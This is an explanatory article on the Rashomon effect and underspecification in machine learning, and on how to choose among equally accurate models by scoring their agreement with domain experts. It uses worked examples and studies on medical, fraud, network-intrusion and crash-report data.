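# Choosing among equally accurate machine-learning models by their agreement with domain experts

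## Why equally accurate models can disagree about how a domain works

A predictive model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to estimate something unknown. For example, it might estimate a patient's risk of kidney injury from blood tests, or a borrower's chance of default from their history. To train a model, a computer adjusts the rule until its estimates fit a collection of past cases. The model's user then checks how well it predicts. On many datasets, many different rules predict about equally well, which statisticians have called the Rashomon effect since 2001. Predictive accuracy then does not settle which model to choose. Two of these models may use different features, or the same feature in opposite directions, and a specialist in the field may find one sensible and the other absurd.

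Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. When the outcome is a quantity, the usual loss is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome. When it is a category, the simplest loss is the share of cases the model gets wrong. A flexible model can reach a low loss on its training cases by memorising them, so practitioners keep some cases back and measure held-out accuracy on those. Loss and held-out accuracy are both averages over many cases, so two models can have the same score while using quite different features.

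Researchers have other tools for finding out how a model uses its features. Feature attribution scores how much the model relies on each feature, in one case or overall. Permutation importance, a simple overall version, shuffles one feature's values across the cases and measures how much the loss rises. A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect on the average prediction. To draw it, the analyst sets the feature to the same value in every recorded case, leaves the other features unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for the next value. The curve might show predicted risk rising with age until 80 and then falling, a pattern a doctor can recognise or dispute.

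*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of model trained on a loan-default dataset from the American credit-scoring company FICO. It scores each by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. Boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) reached 0.789, logistic regression 0.801 and a two-layer additive model 0.806. These differences are smaller than the reported margins of 0.025 to 0.028 over ten test folds. But the models relied on different features, as measured by how much their loss rose when a feature's values were scrambled. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of the logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the feature for how much revolving credit a borrower is using raised the boosted trees' loss by 3% and the logistic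 regression's by 23%. It did not change the loss of the additive model, which relied most on recent credit inquiries. A loan officer would therefore draw a different conclusion from each model about what predicts default.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set collects every model in a chosen class whose loss lies within a stated tolerance of the best. In symbols,

$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\}$$

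where $F$ is the class of models under consideration (all decision trees up to a certain depth, for example), $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give this definition for loss on the training data. Others compute the loss on held-out cases, as an estimate of the loss over all the cases the model could ever meet, a distinction that *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) draws explicitly. In practice nobody can search a large class completely, so $L^*$ is the loss of the best model found. A further variant, in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), measures the tolerance from a reference model that already performs satisfactorily.

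The tolerance in the formula is absolute: it has the units of the loss. Many authors state a relative one instead, $L(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)L^*$. If the best classifier gets 10% of cases wrong, an absolute tolerance of 0.01 admits models that get up to 11% wrong, and a relative tolerance of 1% admits models only up to 10.1%. A bare "within 1% of the best" can thus mean two sets of very different size. (How large to make the tolerance is a practical matter that arises in building the set.)

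The name "Rashomon effect" comes from Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, who took it from a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest example was a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error no more than 1.01 times the lowest. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. In his own experiments, he also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

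### An example with two features

Suppose that an outcome $y$ equals a feature $x_1$ plus random noise with variance 1. A second feature, $x_2$, plays no part in producing $y$, but it rises and falls with $x_1$: both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Consider the models that divide one unit of weight between the two features,

$$\hat y=(1-t)\,x_1+t\,x_2 .$$

The prediction error is the noise plus $t(x_1-x_2)$. The noise is independent of the features, and the difference $x_1-x_2$ has variance $1+1-2(0.95)=0.1$, so the mean squared error is

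$$1+0.1\,t^2 .$$

The best model has $t=0$ and an error of 1, so a relative tolerance of 5% equals an absolute tolerance of 0.05. This tolerance admits every model with $0.1t^2\le 0.05$, or $t$ between about −0.71 and 0.71.

Two models near opposite ends of the range have the same error, 1.049, but use $x_2$ in opposite directions. At $t=0.7$ the prediction is $0.3x_1+0.7x_2$, which puts most of the weight on $x_2$, the feature that does nothing. At $t=-0.7$ it is $1.7x_1-0.7x_2$. The partial dependence plot for $x_2$ is a straight line that rises for the first model and falls for the second. Permutation importance, which measures how much each model relies on $x_2$, does not show this difference, because scrambling $x_2$ raises the error to 1.98 in both models.

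Now suppose the features are two blood tests for the same substance and $y$ is the severity of a disease. A doctor who knows that both readings go up with the disease would accept the model with weights 0.3 and 0.7. The same doctor would reject the other model, because it predicts a lower severity for the patient with the higher second reading when two patients have the same first reading. The doctor is using knowledge that the loss does not contain, but this knowledge does not show which model is closer to the truth, since both are equally far from $t=0$. The accepted model has no negative weight, but it still puts too much weight on the second reading. In a hospital where the two tests were uncorrelated, the variance of $x_1-x_2$ would be 2 and both models would have an error of 1.98, almost twice that of the best model.

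### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines how models that looked interchangeable in one setting can lose accuracy in a new one. The paper calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Underspecification is a property of the whole procedure that produces a model, including its incidental settings, whereas a Rashomon set is defined by a dataset, a model class and a tolerance. If the procedure selects models only by held-out performance, it returns an arbitrary member of the near-optimal group, even when that group includes a model with sound behaviour.

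In each experiment, they retrain the same pipeline several times with a trivial change, usually to the random seed (the number that fixes the computer's random choices). They confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal, then run stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to expose a particular behaviour. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread, rather than the lower average, is the evidence of underspecification, because a flaw built into the data or the design should have hurt all fifty copies about equally.

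The hospital experiment bears more directly on expert judgement. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a precision-and-recall measure. A blood test's value reflects the patient's body, but the time it was ordered largely reflects how the hospital runs, so the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed did so at different points in care for each network. A version trained without timestamps did just as well on held-out data, so this accuracy did not require the dependence on timing that a clinician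 might object to. The researchers call this result preliminary and note that the timing of a test is not purely administrative, since kidney function varies over the day.

These are stress tests of models from 2020, not observations of models in use. Newer studies have found the same pattern and examined its parts separately. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on five benchmark datasets. Each pool varied only one thing: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or the dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They then compared the near-optimal networks with each other, including which features four attribution methods scored highest when two networks made the same prediction.

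On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally left the fewest networks within tolerance, but those networks often disagreed more in their predictions and generally had the least overlap in their top features. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ, which has to be measured separately. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions for the same prediction are evidence that two networks use different features, but do not prove that their internal mechanisms differ.

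### Causes, and what more data can do about them

Parikh's working manuscript *Why are there many equally good models?* (January 2026) divides the causes of this multiplicity into statistical ones (limited data and noise), structural ones (a loss with many separate low points, and unmeasured variables) and procedural ones (the limits of training algorithms and deliberate restrictions on the model class). This division helps predict which remedies will work. Parikh argues that statistical multiplicity gradually disappears as the sample grows but structural multiplicity does not, while procedural multiplicity depends on choices the practitioner could in principle change.

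The simplest case is limited data, where two models with different true losses can score the same on a small sample by luck. In the two-feature example, the standard error of an estimate of $t$ is about 0.32 with 100 cases, so the data can barely exclude a value of 0.7. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.03, and the data exclude 0.7 easily. Parikh's conclusion needs a qualification, though. A larger sample narrows the range of models that the data cannot tell apart, but it does not shrink a Rashomon set whose tolerance is fixed. At a 5% tolerance, the set still runs from −0.71 to 0.71 with unlimited data, because shifting that much weight from $x_1$ to $x_2$ keeps the true loss within the tolerance. More data does give an analyst grounds for a smaller tolerance.

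Noise in the outcome can increase the share of models that count as equally accurate in more than one way. If the noise variance in the example were 4 instead of 1, a relative tolerance of 5% would admit any $t$ between $-1.41$ and $1.41$, including $t=1$, a model that ignores $x_1$ completely. (An absolute tolerance of 0.05 would leave the range unchanged.) Rudin and colleagues describe a less direct effect. Noisy outcomes make the loss vary more from sample to sample, which makes overfitting easier. The analyst notices this and moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction is near-optimal. Adding cases reduces the effect of noise on the estimates but doesn't remove it from the outcomes, so the best achievable loss stays high.

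This is why the effect is so common where people try to predict what other people will do. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes it as prevalent in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. For COMPAS, a well-known reoffending dataset, Parikh cites a count of more than 1,000 small decision trees within 1% of the best. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) says that problems without noise may show the effect less. However, the effect does not require noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, which have little noise but whose classes are so far apart that almost any method succeeds.

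The two-feature example depends on the features being correlated. With correlation $\rho$ the error is $1+2(1-\rho)t^2$, so at 0.99 a model that drops $x_1$ has only 2% more error. Genetics has this problem on a large scale, because many genetic variants are nearly collinear. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure, each using a different set of representatives from the clusters of correlated variants. The scores performed comparably on British test data but varied far more on people outside that group, and the rank correlation between the two performances was only 0.135. More data of the same kind will eventually separate the effects of two features unless they are perfectly correlated, but slowly. If the analyst could collect cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated, a twentieth as many would be enough to estimate $t$ with the same precision.

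Sometimes collecting more of the same data cannot show which model is right. D'Amour and colleagues describe an epidemic in its first weeks, when infections grow exponentially at a rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A high transmission rate with a short infectious period therefore fits them exactly as well as a lower rate with a longer period, but the predicted peaks can be orders of magnitude apart. Choosing between them requires other knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus. Parikh includes unmeasured causes in the same category, along with data that fit several causal diagrams equally well. If $X$ and $Z$ are related only through $Y$, then $X$ may cause $Y$ and $Y$ cause $Z$, or $Y$ may cause both $X$ and $Z$. Observations alone cannot distinguish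 these two cases, although changing $X$ would affect $Z$ only in the first case.

Flexible model classes add a less obvious kind of multiplicity. Some of it is harmless. For example, swapping two units inside a neural network reorders the weights but leaves every prediction unchanged. The rest arises because the loss surface has many low points, and Parikh is right that it persists however large the sample. The function that gives the true average outcome for each combination of features has the lowest possible mean squared error. If a model class can represent that function, all its exactly optimal models agree wherever data occur. With a very large sample and a very small tolerance, the remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about inputs that the training data rarely or never include. Stress tests use such inputs, and a new hospital or population often supplies them.

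The last group of choices, seeds, data order and stopping times, can change the model while barely changing its loss. Better algorithms could in principle remove some of this variation. More data may also help. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations across a Rashomon set became more stable as the training set grew. Restricting the class of models can help or hurt. Parikh notes that a restriction shrinks the set if it keeps the true relationship and excludes bad alternatives, but one that excludes the truth can leave many approximations that are all about equally wrong.

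An expert's knowledge can break any of these kinds of tie only if the Rashomon set contains an acceptable model. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the lowest loss requires a shortcut. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image lacks, so a model that ignores it would score worse on the held-out images. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, every model in the set uses the ink, and a dermatologist would approve none of them. The remedy is then to use different data or deliberately accept lower measured accuracy.

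## Stating what experts expect and scoring a model against it

An expert can help to choose a model from a Rashomon set only after someone has turned the expert's knowledge into a statement that a model can pass or fail. "Predicted risk should rise with creatinine" (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail) is such a statement. "The model should make clinical sense" is not. Such statements take several forms, shown here with mostly medical examples:

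| Form | Example | What to ask the expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer on a case | This patient is at high risk | Label cases without seeing the predictions | Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) |
| Ranking of features | Creatinine matters more than age | Order the features, or rate each one | Correlation between two rankings (Spearman's) |
| List of relevant features | These ten signs indicate the disease | Tick features, or approve a list taken from guidelines | Precision and recall |
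| Direction or shape | Risk rises with creatinine | Say where the curve should rise, fall or stay level | Share of the curve that goes the wrong way |
| Feature that must not matter | The patient's record number | Name the features to rule out | Change in the predictions when the feature is scrambled |
| Image region | The lesion, not the ink around it | Outline the region | Overlap with the region the model used |
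| Preference between models | A's curves are more believable than B's | Compare two models with their accuracy hidden | Share of comparisons a model wins |

It is safer to record an expectation before the expert sees any model, because people can often find a reason for a curve once they have seen it. A preference can't be recorded this early, since the expert has to see both models to compare them. It is also the least specific form of expectation, because it shows which model the expert prefers but not why. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons may still break a rule that the expert cares about.

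### Agreement on answers

Counting how often a model and an expert give the same answer is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a doctor marks 10 of 100 patients as high-risk. A model that calls everyone low-risk agrees with the doctor on 90 patients without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the doctor and the model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at their usual rates but independently of the other. Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the model that flags nobody, $p_e=0.1\times0+0.9\times1=0.9$, so kappa is 0. A model that flags 10 patients, five of whom the doctor also flagged, agrees with the doctor on 90 patients too, but $p_e=0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$ and kappa is $0.08/0.18$, or about 0.44.

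An expert's labels add little when the true outcomes are on record, because accuracy already measures how often a model's answers match those outcomes. The labels are more useful when the outcome is itself a matter of judgement, or for inputs that are rare in the data. An expert's time is limited, so it makes sense to have them label cases on which the near-optimal models give different answers, since a case on which the models all agree cannot help to choose between them.

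### Rankings and lists of features

Few people could put a hundred features in order, but they can rate them one at a time. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, gave three professional fraud analysts a spreadsheet with a row for each feature of an online purchase and a column for each reason behind a decision, such as a suspicious address. The analysts rated every feature from 0 to 4 under each reason. The researchers then took explanations of a fraud model, each naming the six most influential of 112 features, and averaged the ratings of those six:

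$$\text{feature alignment}=\frac{1}{6\times 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{6}s_i(j)$$

where $s_i(j)$ is analyst $i$'s rating of the $j$-th feature in the explanation. Averaged over many purchases, three attribution methods scored between 2.05 and 2.21 when the reason was a sign of fraud, but only 1.22 to 1.28 when the purchase was legitimate. In interviews, the analysts said that all features matter about equally when nothing is wrong. They had no strong ranking for an explanation to match, so the low score is not evidence against the model. Asking for ratings separately for each kind of decision made this visible.

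When an expert does give a full order, Spearman's rank correlation compares it with the model's:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Suppose an expert ranks four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model swaps the top two, giving 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences are 1, −1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$. The reverse order gives −1.

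Swapping the bottom two features also gives 0.8, although an expert would probably care much more about a mistake at the top. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for searching a Rashomon set for the model closest to a given ranking, shows the same problem with five features. The orders 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 both score 0.8 against the expert's 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but only the first keeps the expert's most important feature on top. Scores that use only the top $k$ features can distinguish such orders. *EXAGREE* reports several, including the share of these features that both lists contain, the share in the same position, and the share with the same sign (whether the feature pushes the prediction up or down).

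Often an expert can say which features are relevant but not in what order. The analyst can then compare the model's top $k$ features, $E_k$, with the expert's list, $F$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|E_k\cap F|}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|E_k\cap F|}{|F|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,|E_k\cap F|}{k+|F|}$$

Precision is the share of the model's top features that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that appears among the model's top features, and $F_1$ combines the two. If three of a model's top five features appear on a list of ten, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and $F_1$ is 0.4. A chance baseline is also useful here. If a list covers 10 of 80 features, five features picked at random have a precision of 0.125 on average.

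Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, applied these scores to three models that detect attacks on computer networks. They built a list of features for each type of attack from two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK for attack techniques and MITRE D3FEND for defences. The highest-scoring model depended on the cutoff. With the top 10 features, a plain deep neural network had an $F_1$ of 0.24, against 0.16 for a hybrid network that also models the order of events. With the top 40, the hybrid scored 0.32 and the plain network 0.27. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) came last at every cutoff. For two types of attack the lists contained no features, so recall was zero for every model. Low scores can therefore mean that a list is incomplete, and Alquliti and colleagues recommend revising the lists with feedback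 from users.

People who do not work with machine learning may find even ratings difficult, because they have to imagine how a prediction would change if one input were missing. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, used written explanations instead. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their simplest method counted a word in the sentences as important if it also appeared in the explanation and was not a common word such as "the". This misses synonyms and pronouns, so they also trained a second model to read the explanation together with the sentences, and used that model's word attributions. As a check, three of the researchers went through 60 examples by hand and marked the words they thought the writer had in mind.

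Prasad and colleagues then correlated these word scores with the attributions of the model under test, and subtracted the correlation for an explanation written for a different example. The subtraction corrects for words that receive high attributions in almost any sentence. Among eight language models of that period, accuracy did not predict this score. By the simplest conversion, BERT-base scored highest, at 0.21, with an accuracy of 48%. ELECTRA-large, the most accurate at 58%, scored 0.07.

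### Directions, shapes and features that must not matter

To score an expected direction, the analyst computes the partial dependence plot at values $v_1<v_2<\dots<v_m$ of the feature and counts the steps that go the wrong way. If $g(v)$ is the height of the curve and the expert expects it to rise,

$$V=\frac{\text{number of steps with } g(v_{j+1})<g(v_j)}{m-1}.$$

If a curve of predicted risk against age rises until 80 and then falls, measuring it every ten years from 20 to 90 gives seven steps, one of which falls, so $V$ is 1/7, or 14%. $V$ would be the same whether that fall was small or large. Dividing the fall by the total movement up and down takes its size into account. For a curve that climbs from 5% to 30% and then drops to 28%, this gives $2/27$, or 7%. Weighting each step by the number of patients in that age range gives less influence to ranges where the model had little data.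 The curve is an average, so it can rise while the prediction falls for some patients. Drawing one curve per patient and averaging their violations detects this.

An expert's ranking of features by importance can favour one model while the expected direction of their effects favours another. In the earlier two-feature example, $x_1$ produces the outcome and $x_2$ is only correlated with it, and the models with weights (0.3, 0.7) and (1.7, −0.7) have equal error. Scrambling $x_1$ raises the first model's error to 1.25 and scrambling $x_2$ raises it to 1.98, so this model relies more on $x_2$. For the second model the figures are 6.71 and 1.98, so it relies more on $x_1$. An expert who says that $x_1$ matters more would choose the second model, but one who says that the prediction should rise with both $x_1$ and $x_2$ would choose the first. Both expectations are reasonable, so it helps to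 ask experts about direction as well as importance, and to decide in advance which takes priority.

When a feature must not matter, the most direct test is to scramble it and see whether the predictions change. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one model on images where the colour matched the digit and another on images where the colours were random. On test images with matching colours, the first model was 99.6% accurate and the second 98.1%. When the researchers randomised the colours, the first fell to 46.1% and the second stayed at 98.1%. The test is weaker when features are correlated, because a model may use another feature that carries the same information, so the analyst may need to scramble both together.

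### Image regions

Scrambling requires the analyst to suspect a particular feature. Comparing the regions that a model uses with those a person considers relevant can reveal a problem nobody suspected. Bang and colleagues use a saliency method, which is a feature attribution method for images that scores each pixel's importance to the prediction. They keep the high-scoring pixels as the model's region $S$ and compare it with the human region $H$:

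$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap S|}{|H\cup S|}$$

This "intersection over union" (IoU) is 0 when the regions don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. A second score, the Pointing Game, is 1 if the single most important pixel lies inside $H$ and 0 otherwise. If a person outlines 100 pixels and the model uses 50 of them and nothing else, the IoU is 0.5 but the Pointing Game score is 1. They call the average of either score over all the images "explanation alignment". In the digit experiment, the most important pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of images for the model trained with random colours and in 4.8% for the other model.

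In specialised fields such as medical imaging, experts may have to draw the regions by hand. In other cases, existing annotations are enough. Bang and colleagues used marked corners of the mouth to define a mouth region for models that detect smiles. They trained three copies of one smile classifier, all 92% to 93% accurate, and measured how often each copy's most important pixel fell in different parts of the face. It was in the mouth in 84% of images for the first copy, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. For the nose, the figures were 2%, 54% and 30%. For the skin as a whole, they were all above 99%, so a person who accepts the whole face as relevant would see no difference between the copies.

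The saliency method also affects the scores. Across 195 image classifiers, IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one method, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another on the 150 models it suited. Two models are comparable only if the analyst uses the same method for both. Even then, Bang and colleagues do not consider scores comparable between transformers (networks that process an image in patches) and convolutional networks. The first method marked rectangular patches for transformers and smoother areas for convolutional networks.

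### Written explanations

Language models explain their answers in prose, which can't be scored by comparing regions or feature rankings. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead scores these explanations against criteria set with experts, on seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each task, OpenAI's o3 model surveyed the literature and drafted a list of criteria. One expert then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and checked that colleagues would accept the list. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 greatly increases the risk.

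Another language model, GPT-4o, scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into separate claims and discards those that the input does not support or that do not help explain the answer. It then matches each remaining claim to the closest criterion and gives it 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Discarded claims also count as 0, and the explanation's score is the average over all its claims. "At risk because they are 72" gets 1, while "at risk because they are 37" may get 0.5, since it mentions age but not an age that raises the risk. An explanation with two complete matches, one partial match, one claim that matches nothing and one discarded claim scores $2.5/5=0.5$.

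The average measures precision, not recall, so an explanation with a single good claim would score 1. Havaldar and colleagues note that a good explanation usually mentions three to five criteria, and they separately measure how evenly a model uses all the criteria on the list across many cases.

They tested GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The lowest score was 0.21, for identifying safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery, and the highest was 0.73, for classifying exploding stars. On sepsis, every combination of model and prompt scored between 0.52 and 0.58, too close to support a choice between them. More elaborate prompts did not reliably raise the scores, which correlated only weakly with accuracy.

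Six doctoral students in machine learning checked the scoring on 35 explanations. They rated the matching of claims to criteria as 92% accurate, but the kappa between annotators was only 0.41. Annotators often agree by chance when most labels are "correct", so the 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven experts also reviewed 10 to 20 claims each and largely agreed with the scores, though less so in medicine.

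### Faithfulness and plausibility

A language model can write that it relied on a patient's age when age had no influence on its answer. T-FIX scores the text, not the process that produced the answer, so it would give this claim full marks if the claim matched a criterion. Havaldar and colleagues distinguish expert alignment from both faithfulness and plausibility, which they define as seeming reasonable to an average person. If plausibility instead means matching what a given person expects, then expert alignment is plausibility as judged by an expert.

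Li and colleagues define these ideas for rankings. Let $r_E$ be the ranking in the explanation, $r_M$ the model's true ranking and $r_H$ the human expert's. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\rho(r_E,r_M),\qquad \text{plausibility}=\rho(r_E,r_H),$$

and $\rho(r_H,r_M)$ measures the agreement between the expert and the model itself. Without ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 only when two rankings are identical. An explanation that was perfect on both counts would be identical to $r_M$ and to $r_H$, so those two would also have to be identical. If the model and the expert rank the features differently, no explanation can be perfect on both.

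If a model ranks four features in the same order as the expert but swaps the top two, an explanation that accurately reports the model's ranking has a faithfulness of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8. An explanation that copies the expert's ranking has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. If the model's ranking is the exact reverse of the expert's, any gain in plausibility lowers faithfulness by the same amount.

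An analyst can therefore raise an agreement score without improving the model, just by changing the explanation method. Li and colleagues took a neural network that others had trained on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, and used the weights of a logistic regression in place of an expert's ranking. SHAP, an attribution method that divides each prediction among the features, produced a ranking whose correlation with this reference was −0.04. For the same network, the correlation was 0.86 with permutation importance. At least one of these rankings must poorly reflect what the network does, but there is no known true ranking for a neural network to check them against. Tests that change the inputs and record the predictions, such as scrambling a forbidden feature, avoid part of this problem because they measure the model's behaviour directly.

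### Experts who disagree with one another

If two experts rank four features in the same order except for the top two, a model that matches one expert perfectly scores 0.8 with the other. Averaging experts' ratings can hide such disagreement. A feature that one expert rates 4 and another rates 0 has the same average as a feature that both rate 2.

Agreement among experts also limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses a large dataset in which online participants picked the odd one out of three photographs of objects. Two people who saw the same three photographs agreed only about two-thirds of the time, where guessing would give one-third. In a smaller experiment, 30 people answered the same 1,000 questions, and the majority answer of any 29 matched the remaining person's answer 67.8% of the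 time. A model that matches 67% of individual answers is therefore close to the limit, even though that figure sounds low.

These were members of the public judging everyday objects. Specialists may agree more or less, depending on the question, so at least two should answer the same questions before a model is scored. T-FIX had one expert per task, so it has no figure for agreement between experts. The analyst can then report a score for each expert, or keep only the expectations they share. For example, two doctors who rank the risk factors differently may still agree that each factor raises risk.

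### When a flexible score picks the wrong model

Avitan and Golan's main question was whether the model that best predicts people's judgements is really the one most like them. They took 20 vision networks, each of which turns a photograph into a list of numbers. The similarity $S_{ab}$ of photographs $a$ and $b$ is the inner product of their lists (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The photograph left out of the most similar pair is probably the odd one out:

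$$P(a\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

where $T$ sets how random the answers are. Researchers often improve such predictions by first multiplying each network's numbers by a matrix fitted to the human answers. The score then becomes very flexible, since a network that produces 1,000 numbers per photograph needs a matrix with a million entries. After fitting on 4.5 million human judgements, several networks came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

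Avitan and Golan tested whether this score could identify the right model when they already knew which model was right. They used one fitted network to generate artificial judgements, with as much randomness as the human ones. They then fitted all 20 networks to these judgements from scratch and checked which predicted new ones best. If the score works, the best predictor should be the network that generated the judgements. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, using every network in turn as the generator.

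With a few thousand judgements, the right network, meaning the one that had generated the data, scored best less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With about 100,000 judgements it scored best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80%. The errors were systematic, as one particular network often scored best when another had generated the data. Giving every network a matrix of the same size did not help. The networks that fitting had changed most were among the hardest to identify, which suggests that fitting removes some of the differences the comparison is meant to detect. Less flexible scores identified the right network more often but predicted human judgements less well.

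The percentages apply to these 20 networks and this task, and recovery fell to about 70% when the researchers added ten more networks. The test was also easier than real use because the right model was always among the candidates. Most scores for expert agreement have far fewer adjustable parts than a fitted matrix, but analysts still have to choose settings such as the cutoff $k$, the saliency method and the threshold for a region. An analyst who tries several settings for each model and keeps the best result is fitting the score to the model. In the network-attack study, changing the cutoff from 10 to 40 changed which model scored highest.

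Fixing the settings before scoring any model prevents this. An analyst can also run a small version of the recovery test on a Rashomon set. The analyst treats each model in turn as the expert, adds as much random variation to its answers or rankings as real experts show, and counts how often that model gets the highest agreement score. If another model often scores higher, a small lead in agreement is not a good reason to choose a model. Avitan and Golan suggest using test cases on which the models disagree and putting tighter limits on the fitting. They expect careful choice of cases to matter at least as much as the number of judgements.

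## How much expert agreement varies among models of similar accuracy

In *Accuracy is Not Agreement* (2025), Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma compared nine models that classify road crash reports. One was 83.00% accurate and had a kappa of 0.41 with experts, while another was 81.38% accurate and had a kappa of 0.67. Results like these can support three claims: that models of similar accuracy differ from one another, that they differ in how well they match experts, and that more accurate models match experts less well. Evidence for one claim is not always evidence for the others, because two models can use different features and match an expert equally badly, and agreement can vary widely without rising or falling with accuracy.

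### Crash reports

Each model used a police officer's short description of a crash to classify whether it was related to an intersection. The researchers measured accuracy against a coded field in the same report, using two years of data from Iowa. Four experts, each with at least five years' experience in crash analysis, independently classified 50 of the descriptions.

Five of the models turn a description into a list of numbers and apply a logistic regression to it. Four of these use versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, and the fifth uses a similar tool, the Universal Sentence Encoder. The remaining four models are general-purpose language models, which received a written instruction but no training on crash reports.

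| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence embeddings | 83.00% | 81.63% | 0.41 |
| BERT, word embeddings | 82.89% | 83.67% | 0.44 |
| BERT with GloVe | 81.57% | 85.71% | 0.49 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 81.38% | 89.80% | 0.67 |
| BERT, zero-shot | 58.38% | 89.80% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4 | 79.52% | 92.35% | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus | 78.95% | 93.88% | 0.81 |
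| LLaMA 3 | 77.43% | 91.84% | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 76.82% | 90.71% | 0.72 |

For the first five models, the agreement percentages correspond to 49 descriptions, not 50, so the kappas of 0.41 and 0.67 come from 40 and 44 matches. If neither model were closer to the experts, a gap at least this large would occur by chance at least one time in eight. The 95% intervals that Bhagat and colleagues report for the two kappas (0.35 to 0.47 and 0.58 to 0.74) are too narrow for so few cases. The usual approximation gives about 0.06 to 0.76 and 0.40 to 0.94, which overlap, while the reported intervals do not.

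The study also reports how often each expert's answers matched the coded field, which ranged from 49% to 67%. There were only two possible answers, so the lowest figure is about what random guessing would achieve. The officers may have known things that they left out of the description, they may have defined "intersection-related" differently, or the coded field may contain errors. In any case, a model's "accuracy" here means its agreement with a coded field that the experts often contradicted.

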